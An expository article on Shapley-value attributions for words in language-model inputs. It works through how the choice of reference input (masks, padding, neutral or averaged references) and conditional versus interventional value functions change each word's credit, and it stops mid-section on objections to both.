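# Shapley values for words in text: how the reference input and related words affect the credit each word receives

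## How a word receives a Shapley value

A word-level attribution divides a model's output among the words of its input by giving each word a number. People who build or audit language models use these numbers to find out what a prediction depends on. For example, they can check whether a classifier marked a restaurant review as negative because of "cold" and "rude" or because of the name of the city. A positive number means that the word raised the model's score, and a negative number means that the word lowered it. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Sorry! I wish that went better". The paper's sentiment classifier has an average output of 0.5 and gives this sentence 0.29, and the words' credits add up to the difference of -0.21.

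Measuring how far the score moves when a single word is removed can understate that word's influence. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with a classifier that computes "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of the two inputs is 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the answer true, so neither gets any credit, although together they determine the answer. The paper instead considers every subset of the inputs. With both hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the chance of a true answer is 3/4. With either one visible, it is 1. The two inputs together therefore raise the prediction by 1/4, and each receives 1/8.

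The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule behind that division in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn something jointly and have to share it out. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach the name most people now know it by, SHAP (for SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that, among all explanations that add one number for each input feature to a starting value, only the Shapley values meet three requirements. The sum has to match the model's output, an absent feature has to get nothing, and a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. The proof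 assumes some rule for turning a set of present features into an input the model can process, but it doesn't help in choosing that rule.

### Turning a text into a game

Someone has to build a cooperative game out of a language model before the Shapley value can apply to it, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*.

The players are the units that can receive credit. They can be tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model's software splits a text into), whole words, phrases or sentences. Mosca and colleagues consider the single word a restrictive choice, because words interact strongly and take much of their meaning from context. Some methods therefore credit phrases first and then break them down into words.

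A coalition is the subset of players that is present while the others are absent. Present words stay where they are, but most models cannot process an input with gaps, so a replacement rule determines what happens to absent words. An analyst may delete an absent word, put a mask token or padding in its place, substitute a vector of zeros, hide the position from the model's attention, or sample another word. The input with every player absent is the reference input, which papers often call the baseline. The value function, written v, gives each coalition a number, usually the model's score for the text with the absent words replaced.

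### The formula and its four properties

Let N be the set of all n players and S a coalition that does not contain word i. The Shapley value of word i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in score when word i joins the coalition S, and the fraction in front is the weight of that change. Word i can join a coalition of any size from 0 to n − 1 other words. The factorials give each of these n sizes the same total weight, 1/n, and divide it equally among the coalitions of that size.

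There is a second way to write the same quantity, often easier to picture. Start from the reference input and restore the words one at a time in a random order, noting how much the score changes as each word returns. The Shapley value is the average change over all n! orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here π is the order in which the words return, and P is the set of words that return before word i. Each word returns to its original position whatever the order, so "film" may return first and still be the last word in the sentence.

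The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the complete text's score minus the reference input's score. Symmetry means that two words get equal credit if, for every coalition containing neither, adding one has the same effect on the coalition's value as adding the other. The null player property means that a word gets zero credit if adding it never changes a coalition's value. Linearity means that if a score is the sum of two other scores, each word's credit is the sum of its credits under those two, and that doubling a score doubles every credit.

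Analysts sometimes explain a probability and sometimes the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Shapley values are linear in the output being explained, but neither of these scales is a linear function of the other, so analysts can't convert one set of credits into the other word by word.

All four properties hold for the value function that the analyst has built. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a guarantee about the model itself, because each variant of the method satisfies the properties for its own value function, and these functions differ between variants.

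### "Truly great film", worked through

Take a sentiment classifier and the three-word review "truly great film", with made-up scores on a scale where 0 is neutral. The reference input scores 0. Alone, "truly" scores 0, "great" 2 and "film" 0. Among the pairs, "truly great" scores 3, "truly film" 0 and "great film" 2. The complete text scores 3. Three words can return in six orders:

| Order of return | "truly" adds | "great" adds | "film" adds |
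|---|---|---|---|
| truly, great, film | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| truly, film, great | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| great, truly, film | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| great, film, truly | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| film, truly, great | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| film, great, truly | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **2.5** | **0** |

The coalition formula gives the same result. For "truly", the weights are 1/3 for joining nothing, 1/6 for joining "great", 1/6 for joining "film" and 1/3 for joining both. The changes are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the credit is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5. The three credits sum to 3, the difference in output between the reference input and the complete text. "Film" is a null player.

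"Truly" gets its half point from its interaction with "great". Alone, "truly" adds nothing and "great" adds 2, but together they score 3. The extra point is their interaction, the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that the Shapley value splits every such interaction equally among its members. "Truly" therefore gets half of the extra point, and "great" gets the other half plus its own 2.

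The argument for equal shares is that the interaction would not exist if any of its members were missing. This is reasonable, but it is still a convention. Someone who thinks of "truly" as an intensifier might give it the entire extra point, because it raises "great" from 2 to 3. Someone who adds the words from left to right would give "truly" nothing and "great" all 3. The scores are compatible with all three accounts, but symmetry rules out the last two because the two words are interchangeable with respect to the surplus.

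The average includes two simpler measures. The alone effect is the change in score when a word is the only one added to the reference input. For "truly" it is 0 − 0 = 0. The left-out effect, also called the leave-one-out value, is the drop in score when the word is removed from the complete text. For "truly" it is 3 − 2 = 1. An analyst who used only the alone effect would give "truly" no credit, while one who used only the left-out effect would give it a third of the final score.

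Neither measure divides the score correctly, because the three words' alone effects add up to 2 and their left-out effects add up to 4, while there are 3 points to share. The Shapley formula gives each measure a weight of 1/n. In this example, the credit of 0.5 is exactly halfway between the two measures, as it always is when words interact only in pairs. Interactions among three or more words break this pattern. The two measures also have little weight in longer texts. In a 20-word review, their combined weight is one-tenth, and the other nine-tenths goes to the word's effects in fragments of the text.

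### Estimating the values for longer texts

Each word is either present or absent, so n words form 2ⁿ coalitions, and an exact calculation needs a model call for each one. Three words need 8 calls, 20 words need 1,048,576, and 50 words need about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take more than 35,000 years at a thousand calls a second. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to large language models on financial text, still lists computational complexity as a notable limitation.

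One way around this is to sample orders. The analyst repeatedly draws a random order, restores the words one by one, and records how much each changes the score. Each order takes n + 1 calls and yields one observation for every word. The changes along any order add up to the full difference in score, so their averages do too, however few orders the analyst draws. The individual credits, however, are estimates. In the film example, "truly" adds 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, so an average over 25 random orders has a standard error of 0.1, and halving that takes 100 orders. Pairing each order with its reverse removes this error in the example, because "great" precedes "truly" in exactly one of the two orders and a single pair therefore gives the exact answer. Pairing is less exact for real texts, which contain larger interactions, but Chen and colleagues report that pairing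 of this general kind is easy to implement and effective.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reaches the same numbers by regression. An older method, LIME, fits a linear model to the scores of altered inputs and uses the coefficients as credits, with weights that its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that turn those coefficients into Shapley values. A coalition of s words out of n gets

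$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the reference input and for the complete text, so the fitted line has to pass through both, which enforces efficiency. The film example is small enough to solve by hand. The other six coalitions all have weight 1/3, and the three credits, t, g and f, must sum to 3. "Truly" alone scores 0, so its squared error is t². "Great film" scores 2 and the fit gives 3 − t, so its squared error is (t − 1)². The sum of these two errors is smallest at t = 0.5. In the same way, the errors for g sum to (g − 2)² + (g − 3)², which is smallest at g = 2.5, and the errors for f sum to 2f², which is smallest at f = 0. These three values already sum to 3, so they meet the condition. For a longer text, the analyst samples coalitions according to the weights and solves for all the words at once.

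In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found evidence that stable Shapley estimates require more samples than people tend to use. They tested estimators on 500 restaurant reviews with a sentiment classifier built on BERT, an early and fairly small language model, replacing absent tokens with padding. They ran each estimator with five random seeds and compared the token rankings between runs, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With 200 sampled coalitions, a common setting in the literature, KernelSHAP reached 0.16. With 2,000 it reached 0.37, and with 8,000 it reached 0.63 at about two minutes per review. Sampling 25 orders instead reached 0.84 but took about three minutes per review, because each order requires its own long series of calls to the classifier.

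The correlation of 0.16 covers the entire ranking, so swaps among unimportant tokens may account for part of the instability, but the top of the ranking was also unstable. With 200 coalitions, two runs shared on average only about one of their five highest-ranked tokens. Stability declined as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the credits directly, in under 50 milliseconds per text. Its output doesn't vary with a sampler's seed, but it was trained on estimates that used padding for absent tokens, so its predicted credits also depend on that choice.

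Generative models add another source of noise. If a model samples its answers, the same coalition can score differently on two calls, so v is no longer a fixed function. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, note that the Shapley guarantees assume deterministic inference, and they work out which implementations keep those guarantees when inference is not deterministic.

More model calls reduce sampling error, but the value the estimate converges to still depends on the reference input and replacement rule. Suppose the scores for "truly great film" came from deleting the absent words, and that replacing them with a mask token instead gives both "truly" and "truly film" a score of 1 and leaves every other score unchanged. The interaction between "truly" and "great" disappears, and the exact credits become 1 for "truly", 2 for "great" and 0 for "film". With a million sampled orders,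 the estimated credit for "truly" would be about 0.5 under deletion and 1 under masking, each with a negligible standard error.

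## What the mathematics says about the reference input

Shapley's uniqueness theorem requires a value for every coalition but doesn't restrict how those values are obtained. The analyst therefore has to choose the reference input and the replacement rule before applying the theorem.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) sketch the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among input features. They first subtract the reference input's score from every coalition's value, so that the empty coalition has value 0. Any value function is then a weighted sum of games, each of which has value 1 if every word in a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. The null player property gives no credit to words outside the group, because they never change the game's value. The words in the group are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency divide the 1 equally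 among them. By linearity, each word's total credit is the weighted sum of its shares over all the games.

When missing words are deleted, "truly great film" is the sum of the game for "great", with weight 2, and the game for "truly" and "great" together, with weight 1. When missing words are replaced with the mask token, it is the sum of the game for "truly", with weight 1, and the game for "great", with weight 2. The proof works for both sets of weights and gives no reason to prefer either.

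### Many games, many "unique" values

Papers usually justify Shapley values by their uniqueness. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) argues that the many different ways researchers had built the game undermine this justification. The resulting credits differed so much that the paper calls the uniqueness result "meaningless".

Chen and colleagues also warn that the theorem's guarantees apply to the value function v, but people want guarantees about the model f. For example, someone checking a model for fairness wants any feature the model never uses to receive zero credit. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten patient measurements, seven of which had no effect on its output. One version of the Shapley value, which averages the model's output over patients who share the measurements in the coalition,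 gave those seven non-zero credit. Another version, which replaces absent measurements with fixed values, gave them zero.

These two versions belong to different families of value function. Let x be the text, x_S the words in the coalition S, and r a text of replacement words, of which r_S̄ fills the positions outside S. With a fixed reference, the value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

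The interventional value function draws r from some distribution D, without regard to the words still present, and averages the scores:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional value function averages over complete texts X that contain the present words in their positions:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

In the text "great film", the coalition that contains only "film" is missing the word "great". With a mask token as the fixed reference, the model scores a mask followed by "film". The interventional function puts many different words before "film", including ones nobody would write there. The conditional function uses words in proportion to how often they come before "film" in actual reviews.

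Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the interventional and conditional functions would be equal if the words in a text were statistically independent. Words are not independent, so the choice of function can change the credit they receive. The conditional function can credit a word that the model ignores, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

The term "interventional" still leaves open how to draw the replacement values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* and found several ways to do it. An analyst can take the values together from one real example, draw each from its own frequency distribution, or treat every possible value as equally likely, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in the "1 OR 1" example. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the first two can disagree even about the total credit. Suppose two inputs are always both 0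 or both 1, equally often, and the model multiplies them. Drawing them together gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing them separately gives 0.25, because half of the separate draws are mismatched pairs. In text, separate draws can turn "Hong Kong" and "San Francisco" into "Hong Francisco".

Covert and colleagues treat how to remove features and how to divide credit as independent choices, so the Shapley formula can be used with any removal method.

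### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi's own proposal, Baseline Shapley, applies the Shapley formula to the fixed-reference value function. They state its axioms as properties of the model f. Efficiency and linearity have their usual meaning. A feature gets zero credit if changing its value never changes the model's output. Two features get equal credit if the model treats them interchangeably and their values equal each other in both the input and the reference.

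For numerical features, infinitely many methods satisfy these four axioms, so two more are needed to single one out. Affine scale invariance requires that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leave the credits unchanged. Demand monotonicity requires that, if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in the input does not lower its credit. Subject to some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six axioms.

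The proof uses a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint service. Sundararajan and Najmi shift and flip the features so that the reference is zero and no input is negative. They write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease, apply the theorem to each, and subtract one set of credits from the other.

If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity as the sixth axiom, the unique method is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input. Proportionality requires credits in proportion to the inputs when the model depends only on their sum and the reference is zero. For example, if a model cubes the sum of two inputs, 5 and 1, its output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides this into 180 and 36, and Baseline Shapley into 170 and 46.

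The two extra axioms matter less for words, which have no units and no natural order from low to high. When each word is either present or replaced by one fixed token, Shapley's original theorem already determines how the credit is divided. For text, the more useful part of the result is that its guarantees are about the model. The analyst still has to choose the reference input, and the theorem holds for every choice.

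### Masks, padding and a negative credit for "film"

A simple model shows how the reference affects the credits. It adds up a score for each token, which is 3 for "great", 0 for "film", 0 for a mask token and 1 for a padding token. The input "great film" scores 3.

| Words present | Score with masks | Score with padding |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2 |
| "great" | 3 | 4 |
| "film" | 0 | 1 |
| "great", "film" | 3 | 3 |

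With masks, "great" adds 3 whether it returns first or second, and "film" adds 0, so their credits are 3 and 0. With padding, "great" raises the score from 2 to 4 if it returns first and from 1 to 3 if it returns second, so its credit is 2. "Film" lowers the score from 2 to 1 or from 4 to 3, so its credit is −1 and it appears to count against the review, even though the model adds nothing for it.

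This doesn't violate the axiom that a feature the model never uses gets zero credit. The feature here is the position that "film" occupies, and the model uses that position, since its score changes when padding replaces "film". A position gets zero credit under every reference only if changing the token there never affects the score.

The general rule follows from the Shapley formula. With a fixed reference, the change when word i joins a coalition S is

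$$f(x_{S \cup \{i\}},\, r_{\overline{S \cup \{i\}}}) - f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

The two texts in this difference are identical except at position i, where the first contains the word and the second contains its replacement. A word's credit is therefore its average advantage over its replacement across many partly restored texts. In a model that only adds up token scores w, the rest of the text makes no difference, and the credit is simply

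$$\phi_i = w(x_i) - w(r_i)$$

By efficiency, the credits sum to f(x) − f(r), which is 3 − 0 = 3 with masks and 3 − 2 = 1 with padding.

In the additive model, switching from masks to padding lowers every credit by 1. The differences between words stay the same, but signs can change, and so can any ranking by absolute size. If the review also contained "decent", with a score of 0.4, its credit would go from 0.4 to −0.6, while the credit of "film" would go from 0 to −1. By absolute size, "decent" would rank above "film" with masks and below it with padding.

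In models with interactions, the reference can also move credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), each input gets a credit of 1/2. With a reference of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because the first input equals its reference value. Likewise, a word gets exactly zero credit if the reference has the same word in the same position, however much the prediction depends on it.

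Giving the reference some of the input's own values can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the reference has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, does something similar with a sentence template. The template's blanks contain "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", and the reference values are "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". The credit for "lawyer" is then based on a comparison with "doctor". Replacing "lawyer" with a mask would make a different comparison.

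The difference between masks and padding also appears in trained models. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output on texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens. At 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding, and at 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. The choice between them therefore changes the total credit for any 25-token text by 0.75. They made the comparison for a variant of Integrated Gradients, but the same shift applies to Shapley values because the credits in both methods sum to f(x) − f(r).

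Published studies use different reference inputs. *TextGenSHAP* (2023), which explains text generation from long documents, replaces absent tokens with padding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the embedding of the padding token (the vector that represents it inside the model). *More Than Words* (2021), on text classifiers, uses the token for unknown vocabulary. Comparing the size of a word's credit across such studies requires first checking how the models respond to these tokens.

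### Should the reference be neutral?

Researchers have proposed several criteria for choosing the reference. The developers of Integrated Gradients recommended one for which the model's output is near zero, and Sinha Roy and Kundu follow this advice. In their measurements, masks met this condition better than padding, but only in longer texts. For a single token, the output was 1.36 with the mask and 1.40 with padding, so neither was near zero.

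Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, define a neutral reference by the decision the model is used to make. If a bank rejects applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 0.5, the reference should be an input with a predicted risk of exactly 0.5. The credits then sum to the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the threshold. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 0.9, they sum to 0.4, but would sum to 0.1 if the bank moved its threshold to 0.8. With two classes, the model is also most uncertain at 0.5, and a separate criterion called maximum entropy is based on that uncertainty.

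Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that many different inputs can produce the same neutral output. The choice among them can change the credit each word receives. Suppose that the threshold in the additive word model is zero, and that "good" scores 1 and "dull" scores −1. Two masks form a neutral reference, and so does "good dull". With the masks as the reference, "great" gets 3 and "film" gets 0. With "good dull", they get 2 and 1. Both pairs sum to 3, so neutrality fixes the total credit but not its division between the words.

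To narrow the choice, Izzo and colleagues set every feature to a comparable point in its own range. For a network with one layer, they use the p-th percentile of each feature with a positive weight and the (1 − p)-th percentile of each feature with a negative weight. As p goes from 0 to 1, the output moves from its minimum to its maximum. If it moves continuously, it must cross the threshold at some p, and the feature values at that p form the reference.

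The argument requires activation functions (the functions that transform each unit's input) that are continuous and never reverse direction. It also requires continuous features whose values correspond one-to-one with percentiles. Words don't meet the second requirement, since there is no 40th-percentile word between "dull" and "great", and swapping one word for another makes the score jump. An analyst could instead take percentiles of the numbers in word embeddings, but the resulting vector generally wouldn't match any word. BERT doesn't meet the first requirement either, because its activation function falls slightly before it rises.

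Izzo and colleagues extend the method to deeper networks by breaking them into many single-layer ones, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. They tested it with small networks on 100 synthetic datasets and on credit card defaults. In one test, they replaced the highest-credit features with their averages, retrained the network, and measured how much its performance fell. Averaging over references from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral reference did best on the credit card data. They conclude that the two approaches rank features about equally well, so the main argument for neutrality is that its total is easier to interpret.

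### Can a reference be learned?

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, look for the replacement values that make the game as simple as possible. They use the simple games from the uniqueness proof, and call each group of features whose game has a non-zero weight a causal pattern. The weight of the pattern for a group S is

$$U_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

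For two features, this is their interaction. Ren and colleagues argue that a good replacement removes all the patterns that involve the absent feature and creates no new ones. If the replacement leaves part of a pattern in place, the calculation wrongly counts the remainder as several smaller patterns.

One example is the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), which equals w at p = 3 and q = 4. If the replacement values are 2 for p and 3 for q, the output is zero unless both features are present. The calculation then finds one pattern, p and q together, and each feature gets a credit of w/2. If both replacement values are 1, the calculation finds four patterns (a constant, p alone, q alone, and p and q together), and the credits are −w for p and 0 for q.

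The function's output at (1, 1) is 2w, and moving from there to the input changes it by −w, which is the sum of the second pair of credits. These credits are correct as a comparison with (1, 1). Ren and colleagues call them incorrect, but that requires the further assumption that the simplest game shows how the model really works, which they defend by appealing to Occam's razor.

Their results depend on this assumption to different degrees. On 100 random functions whose proper replacement values the researchers could work out in advance, the learned values were correct about 98% of the time. On a set of arithmetic functions, the learned values gave correct Shapley values for every feature, compared with 83% for zeros and 73% for averages. However, the researchers used the same simplicity principle to decide which credits were correct, so this test mainly shows that the learning procedure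 does what it was designed to do. On small sets of images, the learned values removed more of the original patterns and added fewer new ones than zeros, averages, blurring or conditional replacement. The experiments covered images, tables and formulas. The researchers list the large amount of computation required as a shortcoming.

The simplest possible game for a single text uses the text itself as the reference. No coalition then changes the score, so every word gets zero credit. Learning one reference from many inputs avoids this, but it suits a table, where each column always means the same thing, better than text, where the fifth position may contain "film" in one review and "not" in the next.

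An analyst could instead learn one replacement token for all positions. In the additive word model, the only patterns apart from the constant are single words, with weights w(x_i) − w(r_i). The token that minimises the sum of their absolute values over many reviews has the median word score. If most words score 0, as "film" does, this favours the mask over padding. But if most words in the corpus score slightly above 0, the learned replacement will too, and "film" will again get negative credit.

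*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* instead recommends a reference that fits the context and stays within the natural distribution of the data. But such a reference may not be neutral. For example, "doctor" can replace "lawyer" in a sentence, but the model may have strong associations with doctors.

### Averaging over many references

When no single reference is an obvious choice, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest drawing many and averaging over them. Because Shapley values are linear, the credits from the averaged game equal the average of the credits from the separate games. If half of the references for "great film" are masks and half are padding, "great" gets 2.5 and "film" gets −0.5. These credits sum to 2, the text's score of 3 minus the average reference score of 1.

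Averaging over references makes the result depend less on any one token. It also preserves several of the guarantees of Baseline Shapley. A feature that the model never uses still gets zero, since it gets zero against every reference, and linearity and demand monotonicity also hold. Symmetry between two features holds only if swapping them leaves the distribution of references unchanged.

Averaging over many references takes more computation, in proportion to their number. Izzo and colleagues emphasise another drawback: the analyst can no longer fix the score that the credits start from. That score is now the references' average, which may be far from the threshold at which someone makes a decision. The analyst must also choose which distribution to draw the references from. Replacement words from film reviews and from news articles can have different average scores, and the credits will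 then differ too.

Averaging over references can also hide differences between the credits. Suppose that half of the replacements for "film" score 1 and the other half score −1. "Film" gets a credit of −1 against the first half and 1 against the second, so its average credit is 0, the same as with a mask that scores 0. The spread of the credits across references would distinguish the two cases, and an analyst who has already computed the separate credits can report it without running the model again.

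### What authors should disclose

Sarpong and Commey, whose survey appeared in July 2026, do not recommend one reference for all purposes. They think credits should change with the reference, because changing the reference changes the question being asked. They consider this variation a failure only if researchers don't state which reference they used, or if they present the result as canonical when it depends on that choice.

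They propose a checklist of ten items for any study that reports attributions:

1. the model, and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a score before conversion to probabilities
2. the units that receive credit, and any processing of the credits before display
3. the reference input, or the distribution of references and the number of samples
4. the value function
5. the method of sampling coalitions
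6. the axioms that the method satisfies with these choices
7. the computing budget, random seeds and estimation error
8. a check that the credits change when someone randomises the model's weights or its training labels
9. at least one measure of how well the credits match the model's behaviour, and one of their stability
10. the known failure modes that apply

The list is a proposal, not a standard the field has ratified. Items 3 and 4 would prevent the most obvious misreading of "great film", because a reader who knew that padding was the reference could see that the −1 for "film" is a comparison with padding. But none of the ten items requires a second calculation with a different reference, so a study could comply in full without showing that the −1 becomes 0 when masks are the reference.

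## Words that predict one another in the corpus

Under the conditional value function, a word's credit depends on the corpus as well as the model, because the words still present determine which replacements are likely. This matters whenever one word makes another likely. For example, "San" makes "Francisco" likely in the corpus, whether or not the model uses both words.

### "San Francisco", worked through

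Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 two-word phrases. "Francisco" is the second word in 100 of them, a base rate of 0.1. "San" is the first word in 100 phrases, and "Francisco" follows it in 90 of those, a probability of 0.9. "Diego" follows it in the other 10 and appears nowhere else. A model ignores the first word and scores a phrase 1 if the second word is "Francisco" and 0 otherwise. An analyst wants to explain the model's score of 1 for "San Francisco".

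The two value functions give the same value for three of the four coalitions. With no words present, both average the score over the corpus and get 0.1. With "Francisco" present, with or without "San", both give 1 because the score is 1 whatever comes before "Francisco". They differ only when "San" is present and "Francisco" is absent. The conditional function draws the second word from the phrases that begin with "San", so the average score is 0.9. The interventional function draws it from all 1,000 phrases, so the average stays at 0.1.

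| Words present | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "San" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Francisco" | 1 | 1 |
| "San", "Francisco" | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional function, "San" adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it returns first and 1 − 1 = 0 if it returns second, so its credit is 0.4. "Francisco" adds 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it returns first and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if it returns second, so its credit is 0.5.

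Under the interventional function, "San" adds 0 whether it comes first (0.1 − 0.1) or second (1 − 1), so its credit is 0. "Francisco" adds 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 in either order, so its credit is 0.9. Both pairs of credits sum to 0.9, the phrase's score minus the average score.

The model's output does not depend on the first word, but that word's conditional credit is (p − 0.1)/2, where p is the probability of "Francisco" after it. A word that guaranteed "Francisco" would get 0.45, as much as "Francisco" itself. A word that left the probability at 0.1 would get nothing, and one that lowered it to 0.02 would get −0.04.

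The credits look even stranger for "San Diego", which the model scores 0. The conditional function again gives "San" 0.4, because "San" alone raises the expected score from 0.1 to 0.9. "Diego" gets −0.5, which offsets both the 0.4 credited to "San" and the base rate of 0.1. The interventional function gives "San" 0 and "Diego" −0.1.

### The case for zero

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a word the model doesn't use should get zero credit because removing a feature is an intervention. They distinguish a thing's real features from the values someone feeds into the model. A phrase that begins with "San" probably continues with "Francisco", but typing "San" into the first position of the input doesn't change the second. This is Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. On this argument, a coalition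 sets the present words, so the absent ones should keep the distribution they had before, as the interventional function assumes. The analyst doesn't need to know why the words are correlated, only that the model's inputs cause its output.

Their smallest example has two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1, equally often, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the conditional function credits each input with 1/4. The interventional function gives 1/2 to the first and nothing to the second. Crediting an unused input misleads anyone who uses credits to decide which words to edit. A credit of 0.4 for "San" suggests that replacing the word would lower the score, when replacing it has no effect.

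Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function and used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional function is the right one, and that researchers who tried to bring the approximation closer to the conditional definition were making it worse.

They also tested linear models, taking the correct credit of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from its average. Over 1,000 runs with three simulated features, 1,000 with ten, and 1,000 with smartphone sensor data, the interventional credits came closer to this standard than the conditional ones. However, for a linear model the interventional function yields exactly this standard, apart from sampling error. The experiments show how far the conditional credits depart from the standard, but a defender of conditional credits would reject it.

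Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that the conditional approach treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once. If "San" caused "Francisco" to appear in the input, a causal version of the Shapley value would use only the order in which "San" returns first, giving "San" 0.8 and "Francisco" 0.1. If "Francisco" caused "San", it would use only the reverse order, giving "San" 0 and "Francisco" 0.9. The conditional credits of 0.4 and 0.5 are the averages of these values. Rozenfeld regards the unrealistic inputs of the interventional approach as a practical problem that better data or models can at least partly fix.

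### The case against inputs that never occur

When "San" is present, the interventional function mostly scores phrases that don't occur in the corpus. The second word is "Francisco" in 10% of draws and "Diego" in 1%, so the other 89% produce pairs like "San delicious". The toy model handles these pairs correctly because it only checks for "Francisco", but a trained model may not, because it wasn't trained on such pairs.

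*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) changes KernelSHAP to estimate conditional averages. One of its methods assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution or a closely related one. Another gives more weight to data points that resemble the input on the features that are present. Both methods suit numerical features better than words.

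In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the broadest case for conditional credits. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. If two models give the same output everywhere in that region, the conditional function assigns the same credits for both, while the interventional function may not. Suppose that "San" and "Francisco" always occurred together, with a base rate of 0.1. A model that detected "San" and one that detected "Francisco" would then agree on every phrase in the corpus. The interventional function would give the full 0.9 to "San" for the first model and to "Francisco" for the second. The conditional function would give each word 0.45 for both models.

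Frye and colleagues show why this could matter, using a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained the network further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the average interventional credit for sex fell to zero, while the conditional credits stayed similar. The network had stopped using the sex column, as the zero indicates, but its predictions still differed between men and women because other columns carried much of the same information.

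Their other main experiment used 10,000 generated points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to identify the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest credits. The interventional credits failed this test for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional credits failed far less often.

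The interventional function failed because it combined features from points with different hidden values, and these combinations looked like outliers. The detector correctly flagged them, but their scores were largely unrelated to the point being explained. This is stronger evidence than the census example, since here even someone who cares only about the detector would want the first five features ranked highest. This result depends on the conditional function having the exact distribution of the data, which the researchers knew because they had written it.

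The researchers also report a result that supports both sides: as a model approaches perfect accuracy, the conditional value of a coalition approaches the true probability of the label given the words in it. They tested this with a model that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs and calculated how much accuracy each drug added. The results matched the original model's conditional credits. Conditional credits for an accurate model therefore measure how well each feature predicts the label. But any other equally accurate model would have produced the same credits, even if it used different features.

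### Objections to both

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two functions a "catch-22".

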